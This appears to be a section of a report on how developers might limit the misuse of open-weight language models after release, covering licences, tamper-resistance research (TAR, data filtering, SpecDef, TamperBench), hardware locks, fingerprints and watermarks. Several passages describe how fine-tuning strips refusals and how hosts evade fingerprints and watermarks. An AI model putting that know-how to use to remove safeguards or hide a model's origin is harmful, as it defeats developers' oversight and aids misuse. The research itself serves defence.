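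Developers have not pursued most makers of sexual images because the makers are hard to identify. Identification is not the obstacle in disputes between companies. In early 2025, DeepSeek faced accusations that it had trained its R1 model on the output of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbade. A member of the US Federal Trade Commission publicly called this unfair competition. OpenAI knew who DeepSeek was and had ample money to sue, but had not done so when Henderson and Lemley wrote their article.

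Developers may also be reluctant to enforce their licences because a ruling that enforced their own terms broadly would help websites that sue them over training data, as Reddit has sued Anthropic. In a settlement approved in July 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to end a case over pirated books, far more than a developer could expect to win by enforcing the licence of a free model. This motive is hard to verify because companies are unlikely to announce it.

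If a developer sued and the court ruled that weights have no copyright, the ruling would also weaken the developer's position against everyone else, including people who currently comply because they are unsure of the law. Heretic took down its Llama models after Meta sent a letter demanding it, though no court had decided whether Meta had the right to demand this. As long as such letters work, a developer with a doubtful claim has good reason not to test it in court.

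Another reason for developers not to sue is that they want to keep customers. They release weights partly so that other companies will build on them, and those companies can choose between several good models. If Moonshot had sued Cursor, the next start-up might have picked another developer's model.

This seems the best explanation for Moonshot's friendliness, and it has little to do with the strength of Moonshot's legal claim. The difficulty of finding anonymous misusers and the small reward for suing them would probably discourage developers even if their copyright were secure. Weak claims and fear of precedent probably matter most in disputes with a known rival such as DeepSeek, where the developer has the money to sue and a strong commercial reason to win.

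## Can weights be trained to resist harmful modification?

AI developers have rarely gone to court over their licences, and the people most determined to misuse a model are hard to find. Some researchers are therefore trying to prepare a model's weights before release so that harmful retraining is difficult for anyone.

Researchers usually measure a model's tamper resistance by counting how many steps of fine-tuning it takes to remove its safeguards. Each step adjusts the weights slightly, using one batch of examples.

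Developers want a model that answers ordinary questions well and that a hospital or start-up can still fine-tune cheaply, but that is expensive to retrain for weapons work or abuse. Resistance alone is easy to achieve, since a developer could prevent misuse by overwriting the weights with random noise, but this would also make the model useless.

### How expensive can a defence make an attack?

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A practical defence can therefore only increase the resources an attacker needs. Strengthening it stops helping once breaking it takes as many resources as training a new model without safeguards, because an attacker could do that instead.

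The gap between the compute needed for fine-tuning and this cap is very large. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. The table applies this rule to a model with 8 billion weights, trained on one accelerator (a specialised AI chip) that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Each fine-tuning step uses 32,768 tokens, the batch size in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of models trained without dangerous material.

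| Training | Tokens | Operations | Time on one accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps of fine-tuning | 16 million | 8 × 10¹⁷ | About half an hour |
| 10,000 steps of fine-tuning | 330 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | About 11 hours |
| Training from scratch | 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | About 57 years |

If an accelerator cost $3 an hour to rent, 500 steps would cost less than $2, 10,000 steps about $33, and training from scratch about $1.5 million. Real runs are less efficient. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two accelerators to fine-tune a slightly smaller model for up to 10,000 steps, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that this cost around $200. An individual could easily afford that. Even if a defence held for 10,000 steps, the attacker's computing cost would still be tens of thousands of times lower than the cost of training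 from scratch.

Tamper resistance can raise an attacker's costs only up to the cost of getting a similar model another way, which is often less than the cost of training one from scratch. An attacker might train a copycat model on the defended model's output, or download another open-weight model that is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. If a developer invests in tamper resistance and its competitors do not, the main effect may be that attackers use the competitors' models instead.

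Nobody knows how these figures change for the largest models. A larger model has more weights to adjust, so each step takes more computation, but it might need fewer steps. The forum post reports no known rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size.

### Training against simulated attacks

One approach is to rehearse the attack before release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, they use one that pushes the model's internal signals on dangerous topics towards random noise. They then repeat four steps, 750 times in their main experiments:

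1. Take a copy of the current weights and fine-tune it for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the dangerous knowledge the copy has recovered.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the next copy will recover less.
4. In the same adjustment, keep the original model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

This is a two-level objective because one training process sits inside another. Let θ stand for the model's weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack A. TAR searches for the θ that minimises

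a × [average of R(A(θ)) over the simulated attacks] + b × K(θ)

R is low if the attacked copy still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and K is low if the unattacked model still handles harmless text well. K combines the model's ordinary prediction error with a penalty for drift between its internal signals and those of the starting model. The inner level is the attacker's fine-tuning, which produces A(θ), and the outer level is the developer's choice of θ. The constants a and b set the balance between resistance and usefulness. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set a to 4 and b to 1.

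It may not be feasible to calculate exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 later training steps. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore approximate this effect by treating each attack as if it added a fixed change to the weights.

How well TAR works depends heavily on the choice of R. Earlier researchers had tried to maximize the attacker's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack, then fell. Maximizing entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the possible next words, worked better. A model with very high entropy is close to guessing, and TAR eventually kept the attacked copies in that state for all 64 steps.

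Researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's smaller models, using multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but not itself dangerous, and guessing would score 25 percent. The researchers then attacked the model in up to 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning.

| Subject | Score with no defence | Score with TAR, before attacks | Score with TAR, average after attacks | Score on harmless subjects, without and with TAR |
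|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

The other defences in the comparison did much worse than TAR. After the attacks, the models they protected had average biosecurity scores between 61 and 66 percent, not far below the undefended model's. But TAR also lowered the model's scores on harmless subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. That is a large loss for customers who never intended harm, and some of them would presumably choose a different model.

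TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 percent against the ordinary one. The TAR model's score on a standard test of conversational ability also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Leaving dangerous material out

A model trained only to suppress dangerous knowledge can often recover it quickly with further training. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from acquiring such knowledge by removing dangerous material from its training data.

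Hundreds of millions of documents are too many for people to read, so O'Brien and colleagues designed a two-stage automated filter. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents related to biological threats, then searched the training data for those terms. More than 90 percent of the documents in the training data contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further review. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged the rest by their meaning. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

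The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that failed the word search, about 8 percent of the main training data. This must have removed a lot of harmless biology text. Even so, the 6.9-billion-weight models did no worse on standard tests of unrelated subjects.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied to a finished model. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals on harmful topics. Filtering could therefore help a developer worried that customers will weaken safeguards by accident.

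Training for 10,000 steps takes little computing power, but an attacker also needs training data. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the bottleneck. The WMDP benchmark and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and they contain only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous information. An attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. But nobody has established how good the data needs to be, and a well-funded group could probably pay for good data.

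Even more extensive filtering would not stop models from using dangerous information that someone supplies to them. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made the models less able to use supplied information, but none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The danger is limited because a person who has already found the right document may not need the model much. An expert assistant that could find and combine many such documents would be more worrying.

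Filtering training data seems to help a model resist fine-tuning that teaches harmful knowledge, but not fine-tuning that teaches harmful behaviour. A model needs particular facts to explain a laboratory procedure, and those facts appear in a small share of its training data, but it needs no special facts to be rude. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained after filtering out toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Even if the makers of Wren, the polite chatbot imagined earlier, had removed every racist sentence from its training data, the stranger who turned it into Gutter could probably still have taught it to write racist abuse.

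The developer also has to decide what to filter before an expensive training run, and it may not discover a mistake until the run ends. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats, but this did not improve on filtering alone. It often raised the models' scores on the test, perhaps because even false biology helped them guess the answers.

### Making further training slow

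A third approach changes how the weights respond to training. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error, and chooses each step using only the slope of the loss at the current weights. Large steps work where that slope changes gradually, but where it changes sharply they can overshoot the low point, so training has to take smaller steps.

The Hessian is a table of numbers that describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. The safe step size is roughly 1/L, where L is a bound on that curvature. In favourable conditions, the number of steps that the best simple training methods need grows with the square root of L, so making the curvature 10,000 times greater would mean about 100 times as many steps. Past a certain point, safe steps become so small that they are lost to rounding errors, and the model stops learning.

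*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to try to make a model hard to fine-tune for harmful tasks while keeping it useful for others. It adds terms to the model's original training that target the Hessian's condition number, which is the ratio between its largest and smallest curvatures. Training tends to be slow when this ratio is high. The theory covers only linear models, which are far simpler than language models, but the paper also tests the method on some deeper networks.

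*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpecDef, a method for full-sized language models. SpecDef greatly enlarges some of the numbers that determine how strongly a layer of the model responds, and adds another layer that cancels the effect. This increases the model's curvature without changing its output.

A training step that is safe for one model can wreck another that produces the same outputs. Suppose a model's output is a × b × its input, with a and b both equal to 1. If training increases b by 0.01, the output grows by 1 percent. If a is instead 1,000 and b is 0.001, the output starts out the same, but the same increase in b makes it 11 times as large.

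Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds, and scores on general tests hardly changed. When Rosati and colleagues tried to fine-tune a treated language model for harmful purposes, the model usually broke down within about 20 steps if the treatment was strong enough. They also treated an image generator from which other researchers had removed the ability to produce nudity. Fine-tuning restored nudity in more than half of the untreated model's test images, but in none of the treated model's. A broken image generator would also produce no nudity, and Rosati and colleagues count a breakdown as a success for the defence.

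SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, which is a serious drawback for a developer that wants people to build on its model. It would stop a hospital from training the model on medical notes, just as it would stop someone from training it to help build a weapon. The added layers also make the model larger. Applying SpecDef throughout a small model increased its size from about 360 million parameters to 876 million.

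Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on their own approach. Someone who understands the defence can restore fast training by making the model larger, and the computation this requires grows only in proportion to the model's size. In one of their tests, undoing the defence increased the time per training step from 2.7 seconds to 7.5. The proof covers a broad class of methods that slow training, not just SpecDef. The researchers conclude that such methods might prevent accidents and discourage attackers with little skill or money, but would not stop a government developing weapons.

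### From thousands of steps to several hundred

Researchers who propose defences against harmful modification often report that their defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that, in tests by other researchers, such defences withstood only several hundred training steps.

Part of this gap may come from mixing up units. Casper and colleagues count the claims in examples and the outside results in steps. A single step can use many examples, so a defence that survives 10,000 examples in batches of 32 has survived only about 310 steps. But units do not explain the whole gap, because an early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, according to Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. A later version of the TAR paper, which cites their criticism,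 claims only hundreds.

Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise, using the inventors' released models and only the kinds of attack that the inventors had considered. Small changes to the tests altered the results drastically. Both defences could fail when the tests accounted for chance variation between training runs. Results also changed when the researchers used different software for the same training, adjusted its settings slightly, or reworded the prompts used to test the model afterwards.

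Even a careful defender has to guess in advance what attackers will try, while an attacker can examine the finished model and make as many attempts as their resources allow. TAR trains a model against a limited set of simulated attacks, so it makes sense that it works best against similar ones. Average results across many attacks can also be misleading, because an attacker needs only one that works.

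Data filtering has had less outside testing, and the results are harder to interpret. Rosati and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning a range of defended models needed to score 60 percent on WMDP's biology questions. The strictly filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* reached that score after about 126 steps under one training setting, but was still at 48 percent after 510 steps under another. *Deep Ignorance* reported much longer resistance, of 10,000 steps, but it used harder versions of the benchmark because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original. Some of the filtered model's improvement in the tests by Rosati and colleagues may therefore reflect better test-taking rather than more knowledge of biology.

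Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A model's rating might similarly state what kinds of fine-tuning the testers tried, how much data they used and how much they spent. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, takes measurements throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, so that a buyer could distinguish a safeguard that weakens gradually from one that fails suddenly.

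### TamperBench

The broadest comparison so far is *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful material, two fine-tuned it on harmless material, and one disturbed its internal signals while it was running, without changing the weights. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences.

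The benchmark measures harm with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model complies with a harmful request and gives a specific, convincing answer. It measures usefulness with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations for each combination of model and attack, and recorded the most harmful result among those that reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10 percent. Without this limit, an attack could appear successful by producing a model that complied with every request but was too damaged to be useful. When the limit was not applied, one attack cut a Qwen model's accuracy from 59 percent to 18 percent.

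Each of the 21 models failed against at least one kind of tampering, which pushed its score above 0.74 while leaving it nearly as capable as before. The table ranks some of the models by their worst result.

| Model | Highest harm score after tampering |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL, a relative of circuit breaking | 0.87 |
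| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | About 0.76 |

TAR has the best result in this table, but the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended version. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. An attacker would gain less from the TAR model partly because it is less useful to everyone.

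The differences among ordinary models are small and do not follow a simple pattern. Qwen models that had been through the developer's final stages of training were somewhat harder to corrupt than the raw versions, but the reverse was true for Llama. Llama's trained versions seem to have scored higher because they gave better answers to harmful requests, not because they refused less often. In a few preliminary tests on larger models, the largest, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, scored 0.93.

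Fine-tuning on harmful material was the most effective kind of tampering, with average scores between 0.76 and 0.84. Fine-tuning on harmless material also raised the scores, so companies that adapt models for ordinary work should test them again afterwards.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Two ruined the Llama models' general knowledge and still left them harmful after tampering. The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data. This attack is closer to what might happen if a company fine-tuned a model on customer messages and failed to notice a few abusive ones. After careful adjustment, a defence called Booster reduced one Qwen model's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07.

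TamperBench studied models that refuse harmful requests, not models that lack dangerous knowledge, so its results are not evidence against data filtering. Refusal is probably harder to protect, because an attacker can remove it without teaching the model anything new.

### Permitted and forbidden training can look the same

Tamper resistance mainly serves the power to forbid a modification, one of the four powers a developer might want to keep. Its practical advantage over a licence term is that the developer does not have to discover a breach, identify the person responsible or persuade a court that it owns the weights. The developer also does not need a pass-on clause for this limit, because every copy of the file includes the defence.

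Resistance to modification does much less for the developer's other powers, such as withdrawing a model or restricting its use. A resistant model keeps running after the developer wants to withdraw it. It can also be misused without any retraining. The diet supplement company that invented endorsements from real doctors might have managed just as well with a resistant model, if the original was willing to write advertisements. Filtering the training data can prevent some uses, since a model that never learned virology cannot explain it from memory, but it removes the subject for harmful and harmless purposes alike.

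That distinction matters most when good and bad uses need the same skill. Casper and colleagues give the example of computer security, where defending a system takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it. A licence can allow a bank to look for weaknesses in its own network and forbid it to break into anyone else's. Nothing in the weights could distinguish the two, because the difference lies in who owns the network and whether the owner agreed.

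Wren has the same problem. Suppose a company that moderates online forums wants to fine-tune Wren to recognise racist abuse, and does this partly by having it write thousands of realistic examples. The company might use much the same training data as the stranger who made Gutter. If Wren's developer made this kind of training prohibitively expensive, it would block a customer to whom it would gladly have licensed the model.

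The developer could get around this by releasing a restricted model to the public and giving approved customers an unrestricted one. But it would then have to rely on a contract to control what those customers did with it.

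## Can weights be locked to their developer or traced back to it?

A developer that gives an unrestricted model to approved customers can supplement its contract with technical measures. It can lock the weights so that the model runs only with the developer's permission, which can prevent misuse. It can also give the model a fingerprint, a hidden trait that can be tested for later. A fingerprint can't prevent misuse, but it helps show afterward that a suspect model derives from the developer's.

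### Opening weights inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, known as a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner cannot look into. Suppose a developer wants a bank to run a model on the bank's own machines without being able to copy it. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, describe a method that works roughly like this:

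1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the bank with a program for running the model.
2. The bank starts the program in the isolated area, and the chip produces a signed record of the software it has loaded.
3. The developer checks the record to make sure that nobody has altered the program, then sends the decryption key directly into the isolated area.
4. The program decrypts the weights there and answers the bank's requests.

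The bank can copy the encrypted file, but the copies are useless without the key. The developer has to trust the chip makers, and Cheng and colleagues note that people have found a number of security flaws in such hardware. One successful attack could expose the unencrypted weights, and the developer could not lock them again. The bank depends on the developer to keep supplying keys.

The protection can slow a model only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems answered requests about 1 to 3 percent more slowly with it on, but standard software could lose 30 to 40 percent of its speed. Much of that loss came from encrypting each command to the graphics chip, which added about 12 millionths of a second per command. Bundling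 the commands removed most of the delay. Training on eight chips was 10 to 13 percent slower, which would matter to a bank that wanted to fine-tune the model. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

Similar locks could work on phones. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes TZ-LLM, a system that keeps a model encrypted on the device and decrypts its layers as it needs them. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licences tied to the hardware that would stop a customer from moving the weights to another device.

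### Permission for each request

Cheng and colleagues, several of whom are at the Sentient Foundation, propose OML ("open-access, monetizable, loyal"), which is meant to let developers control each use of a model. Anyone could download the model and run it locally. For each request, the user would send a code derived from the request to a platform acting for the developer, which would return a digital permission valid only for that request. Without the permission, the model would give useless answers.

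A permission check at the start of the program would not be enough, because someone with the whole file could delete it. Secure hardware can protect the check, or obfuscation can make it hard to find by scrambling the program. Obfuscation is cheap, but Cheng and colleagues accept that a determined team would eventually break it.

Cryptography offers the strongest protection in theory. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the OML version, the platform encrypts the user's request, the user runs it through the encrypted weights, and the platform decrypts the answer. The user never has readable weights, but the platform must handle every request and answer, much like hosting the model on the user's computers. Fully homomorphic encryption is also far too slow for large models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that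 secure hardware is currently the only practical way to protect a running language model.

A developer could save computing power by locking only some of the model's layers. An attacker might then pay for many answers and use them to train replacements for the locked layers. Cheng and colleagues estimate the attacker's cost as

price per request × number of requests needed + cost of training

Hypothetically, if an attacker needed 10 million requests at one cent each, they would cost $100,000. Raising the price would deter attackers, but honest customers would also pay more. It is also hard to know how many requests an attacker would need to copy part of a real language model.

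| Type of lock | What the user receives | Whom the user must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Encrypted weights that open only inside approved chips | The chip makers, and the developer to keep supplying keys | Compatible chips and some loss of speed |
| Obfuscation | A scrambled program containing the model | The developer, since the program is hard to inspect | Little speed, but weak protection |
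| Homomorphic encryption | Weights that stay encrypted while the model runs | The platform, which sees the requests | Far too slow for large models |
| Partial lock | A model with some layers locked | Depends on how the developer locks them | More protection makes the model slower |

How much the developer can control depends on what the user sends to the platform. If the platform receives only a scrambled code, it can count requests and charge for them, but it cannot distinguish an honest advertisement from a fake endorsement. If it receives the request itself, it can refuse harmful ones, but the user loses privacy. A program inside secure hardware could reduce this conflict between control and privacy by applying the developer's rules locally, though it still could not detect what the user did with the answer.

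### Is a locked model still open-weight?

Anyone might be able to download a locked model, but they could not read the file or freely change it. Cheng and colleagues compare a locked model to a compiled program distributed without its source code. It seems misleading to call such a model open-weight, even if the download is free.

A locked model has some advantages over a hosted one, because users can run it on their own machines and the developer cannot secretly replace their version. But the developer can stop issuing permissions, which would make the model useless to an activist the developer wanted to cut off, or to a broadcaster that wanted to build on it without asking anyone.

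A lock restores much of the control a developer loses by handing over ordinary weights. The developer can withdraw the model and decide who may fine-tune it. Unlike training for resistance, a lock would let Wren's developer approve the forum company's fine-tuning and refuse the stranger's. It would also provide the remote control that BigScience's licence reserves but an ordinary weights file doesn't support.

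### Planting a fingerprint

A developer that wants people to use its weights freely can plant a fingerprint in them instead. Suppose Wren's developer writes a secret list of ordinary-looking questions, each with an unusual but sensible answer. The answer to a question about how to spend a rainy afternoon might begin with "Origami". The developer fine-tunes Wren on these pairs before release. If it later suspects that an online service is running Wren under another name, it can use the service as an ordinary customer, ask the same questions, and count how many answers match.

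In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) choose each fingerprint's answer from the words the model might say next, ranked by probability. They skip the most likely words, which together account for 80 percent of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. Completely random answers would be more distinctive, but teaching them to the model damages its other abilities more. The team planted 24,576 fingerprints in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of performance.

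A developer needs many fingerprints because using one to prove a match may reveal its question, which a dishonest host can then block. The developer can also give each customer's copy a different set, so that a leaked model can be traced to the customer it came from. Customers might cooperate to hide the source, so Nasery and colleagues assign each fingerprint to a random selection of copies. In simulations with three cooperating customers, this nearly always identified one of them when there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total.

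Researchers can also find fingerprints that nobody planted. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares patterns in models' weights. A developer could use this method for a model it released years ago, but it would need the suspect model's weights, so it could not test a service that only answers questions.

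### How often would a match happen by chance?

An unrelated model will sometimes give the expected answer by coincidence. If it does so with probability p, and the checks are independent, the chance that it passes all k checks is pᵏ. If p is 2 percent, the chance of passing all five checks in a five-check test is 0.02⁵, or about 1 in 312 million.

Fine-tuning may erase some fingerprints, so the developer might accept fewer matches. An unrelated model has about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of passing at least five of ten checks, and about a 1 in 1,200 chance of passing at least three.

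The chance of at least one false match grows with the number of models the developer tests. If it applied the five-out-of-ten rule to three million unrelated models, about as many as Hugging Face hosts, it should expect about two false matches. A match is therefore stronger evidence against a company the developer already had reason to suspect than against one it found by testing many models.

The calculation also assumes that the developer knows p and that the checks are independent. Ten questions about rainy afternoons would be a poor choice, because a model that answered one with "Origami" might well give the same answer to the others. The developer should also be able to prove that it chose the questions before it saw the suspect model's answers, since otherwise it could have picked questions whose answers matched by chance.

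Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, use a more cautious rule. To keep the chance of a false match below α, they require more matches than

kp + √((k/2) × ln(1/α))

rounded up. They ask 100 questions, estimate from unrelated models that p is at most 2.95 percent, and set α at 1 in 1,000. The formula gives 21.5, so they require more than 22 matches.

### Do fingerprints survive fine-tuning?

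Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 8,192 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. More than 60 percent of the fingerprints survived, which would be plenty for a test. But when Sun and colleagues planted 1,024 fingerprints of this kind in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, the fingerprinting failed their test after fine-tuning on Alpaca and on three other datasets.

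They compared six methods, including their own, PROSE. PROSE trains the model to structure the conclusions of its maths answers in particular ways, whatever words it uses. They also tested whether a model distilled from the fingerprinted one inherited the fingerprint.

| Method | What the developer plants | Fine-tuning tests passed | Found after distillation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | Hidden structures in maths answers | 4 of 4 | Yes, if at least 5% of the questions were maths |
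| CTCC | A response to a pattern across several messages | 4 of 4 | No |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Eight secret questions with a set reply | 3 of 4 | No |
| Chain & Hash | Ten questions with replies chosen by a cryptographic formula | 2 of 4 | No |
| Semantically conditioned watermark | A bias in the wording of maths answers | 1 of 4 | No |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | 1,024 questions with unusual replies | 0 of 4 | No |

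*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) had reported much better results for its fingerprint, which survived fine-tuning on French conversations in three models. One was a version of Qwen2.5-3B, in which Instructional Fingerprinting failed. Sun and colleagues found the reverse with the same French dataset, and each team found that its own method worked best. Differences in how the teams planted the fingerprints or trained the models might explain the conflict, but a developer could hardly rely on either method without testing it on its own model.

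Merging a fingerprinted model with another can also erase the fingerprint. *DNF* (2026) reports that one method's fingerprints had mostly disappeared when the two models contributed about equally to the merge, while those from Instructional Fingerprinting survived much better.

All these tests involve ordinary changes, but someone trying to avoid detection is harder to catch. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published methods against a dishonest host that had the weights and knew how each method worked, but didn't know the secret questions. The host completely defeated eight methods and hid 94 and 65 percent of the fingerprints for the other two, while keeping the models useful to customers. Fingerprints therefore seem more likely to catch a careless company than a determined one.

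### Watermarks in a model's text

A watermark is a pattern in the text a model writes, so the developer can check for it without querying the model. In one common method, a secret key divides the possible words into two groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one group. A reader won't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words in a long passage and find more than chance would produce.

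A host can add the watermark as the model chooses its words, but anyone who has the weights can leave out that step. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to train the watermark's bias in word choice into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-2-7B, then changed the model in ways that users commonly do. The table gives the share of the model's texts that the detector caught when set to wrongly flag 5 percent of unmarked texts.

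| Change to the model | Watermarked texts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% |
| Lightweight fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 52% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% |
| Merge made up mostly of the unmarked original | 4% |

A detection rate of 4 percent is no better than chance. Other watermarks in the study had similar problems. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that its own watermark held up better than three others in later tests on the same model, but all of them weakened with fine-tuning.

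In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) simulate merging during training, much as TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this improved detection after one kind of merge by 25 percentage points on average. But fine-tuning alone still cut detection from about 98 percent to between 15 and 40 percent. The detector was set to make fewer mistakes than in the earlier study.

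### Copying a model through its answers

A bank that cannot read a locked model's weights might still save the model's answers and train a similar model on them. If the answers carry a watermark, the new model can inherit traces of it, which gives hosts a reason to use watermarks as well. Anthropic adds them to text from Claude models released since August 2026, according to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026).

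Chang and colleagues at Meta test a suspect model by comparing its answers with text that the original model wrote under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. If the suspect model had never learned from the watermarked text, the real key would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the closest match. For each of three watermark settings, they trained 1,200 models on watermarked maths answers. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the test detected 79 percent of the models in the easiest setting and 45 percent in the hardest, compared with 29 percent and 1.3 percent for the best earlier method.

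The test has to cover the right subject, as it worked poorly when the researchers asked these models about programming instead of maths. In the hardest setting, it did no better than chance when 10 percent or less of the training text carried the watermark. Further fine-tuning on unmarked text sharply reduced detection, even though the traces remained in the weights.

Other methods require more information or more control. *TextSeal* (2026) detects its watermark in a distilled model, but the test requires access to that model and the text it was trained on. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) selects the original model's words so that they should be especially easy to detect in any model trained on them.

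### What would a match prove in court?

A fingerprint is most useful for showing where a model came from, especially when a company has removed the kind of file names that exposed Cursor and Rakuten. Like the near-identical weights in the Douyin case, a strong fingerprint match might lead a court to expect an explanation from the defendant, or to order it to disclose its weights and training data. The developer could then run more reliable tests that require this information.

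Proving where a model came from is only part of a licence claim. Suppose a developer fingerprints its model and releases it with use restrictions. Start-up A then reposts the model without the restrictions, and company B uses A's version to write fake endorsements. A fingerprint match would show that B's model derives from the developer's, but not that B accepted the licence, because every public copy carries the same fingerprint, including copies from pages that never mentioned the restrictions. The match also would not show that the developer owns a copyright in the weights.

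The fingerprint also would not show what B used the model for. A watermark in the endorsements could show that the model probably generated them, but anyone with the model can produce text with the same watermark. The developer would need other evidence, such as payment records or B's website, to connect the endorsements to B.

Even a purely commercial term may require proof of more than a model's origin. Cheng and colleagues argue that Meta can enforce the user threshold in Llama's licence only if it can recognise models derived from Llama. Meta would also have to prove how many users a company had.

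Individual fingerprints would help more if the developer had given the weights to a few known customers. If a leaked model carried the bank's fingerprint, the developer would know that the bank's copy had leaked, but not whether the bank had sold the weights, an employee had taken them home or a thief had broken in. That would matter less if a contract made the bank responsible for any leak.

In distillation cases, a watermark match may similarly show that a company trained its model on the developer's text without proving that it bought access and agreed to the terms, because it might have found the text in a public dataset. A company may also have copied the model even if a test finds nothing, because fine-tuning or deliberate evasion could have hidden the evidence.

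Cheng and colleagues try to make a breach easier to prove. Their first practical version of OML relies on fingerprints rather than a lock. Companies that host a model sign a licence, put down a deposit and record a permission for every request. Inspectors then pose as customers and ask fingerprint questions. If a host gives the expected answer but has no permission on record for that request, it has broken the agreement and can lose its deposit. The developer does not have to own a copyright or prove what anyone used the model for, but the system works only against hosts that signed up.

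## Who else can enforce limits after release, and should developers do it?

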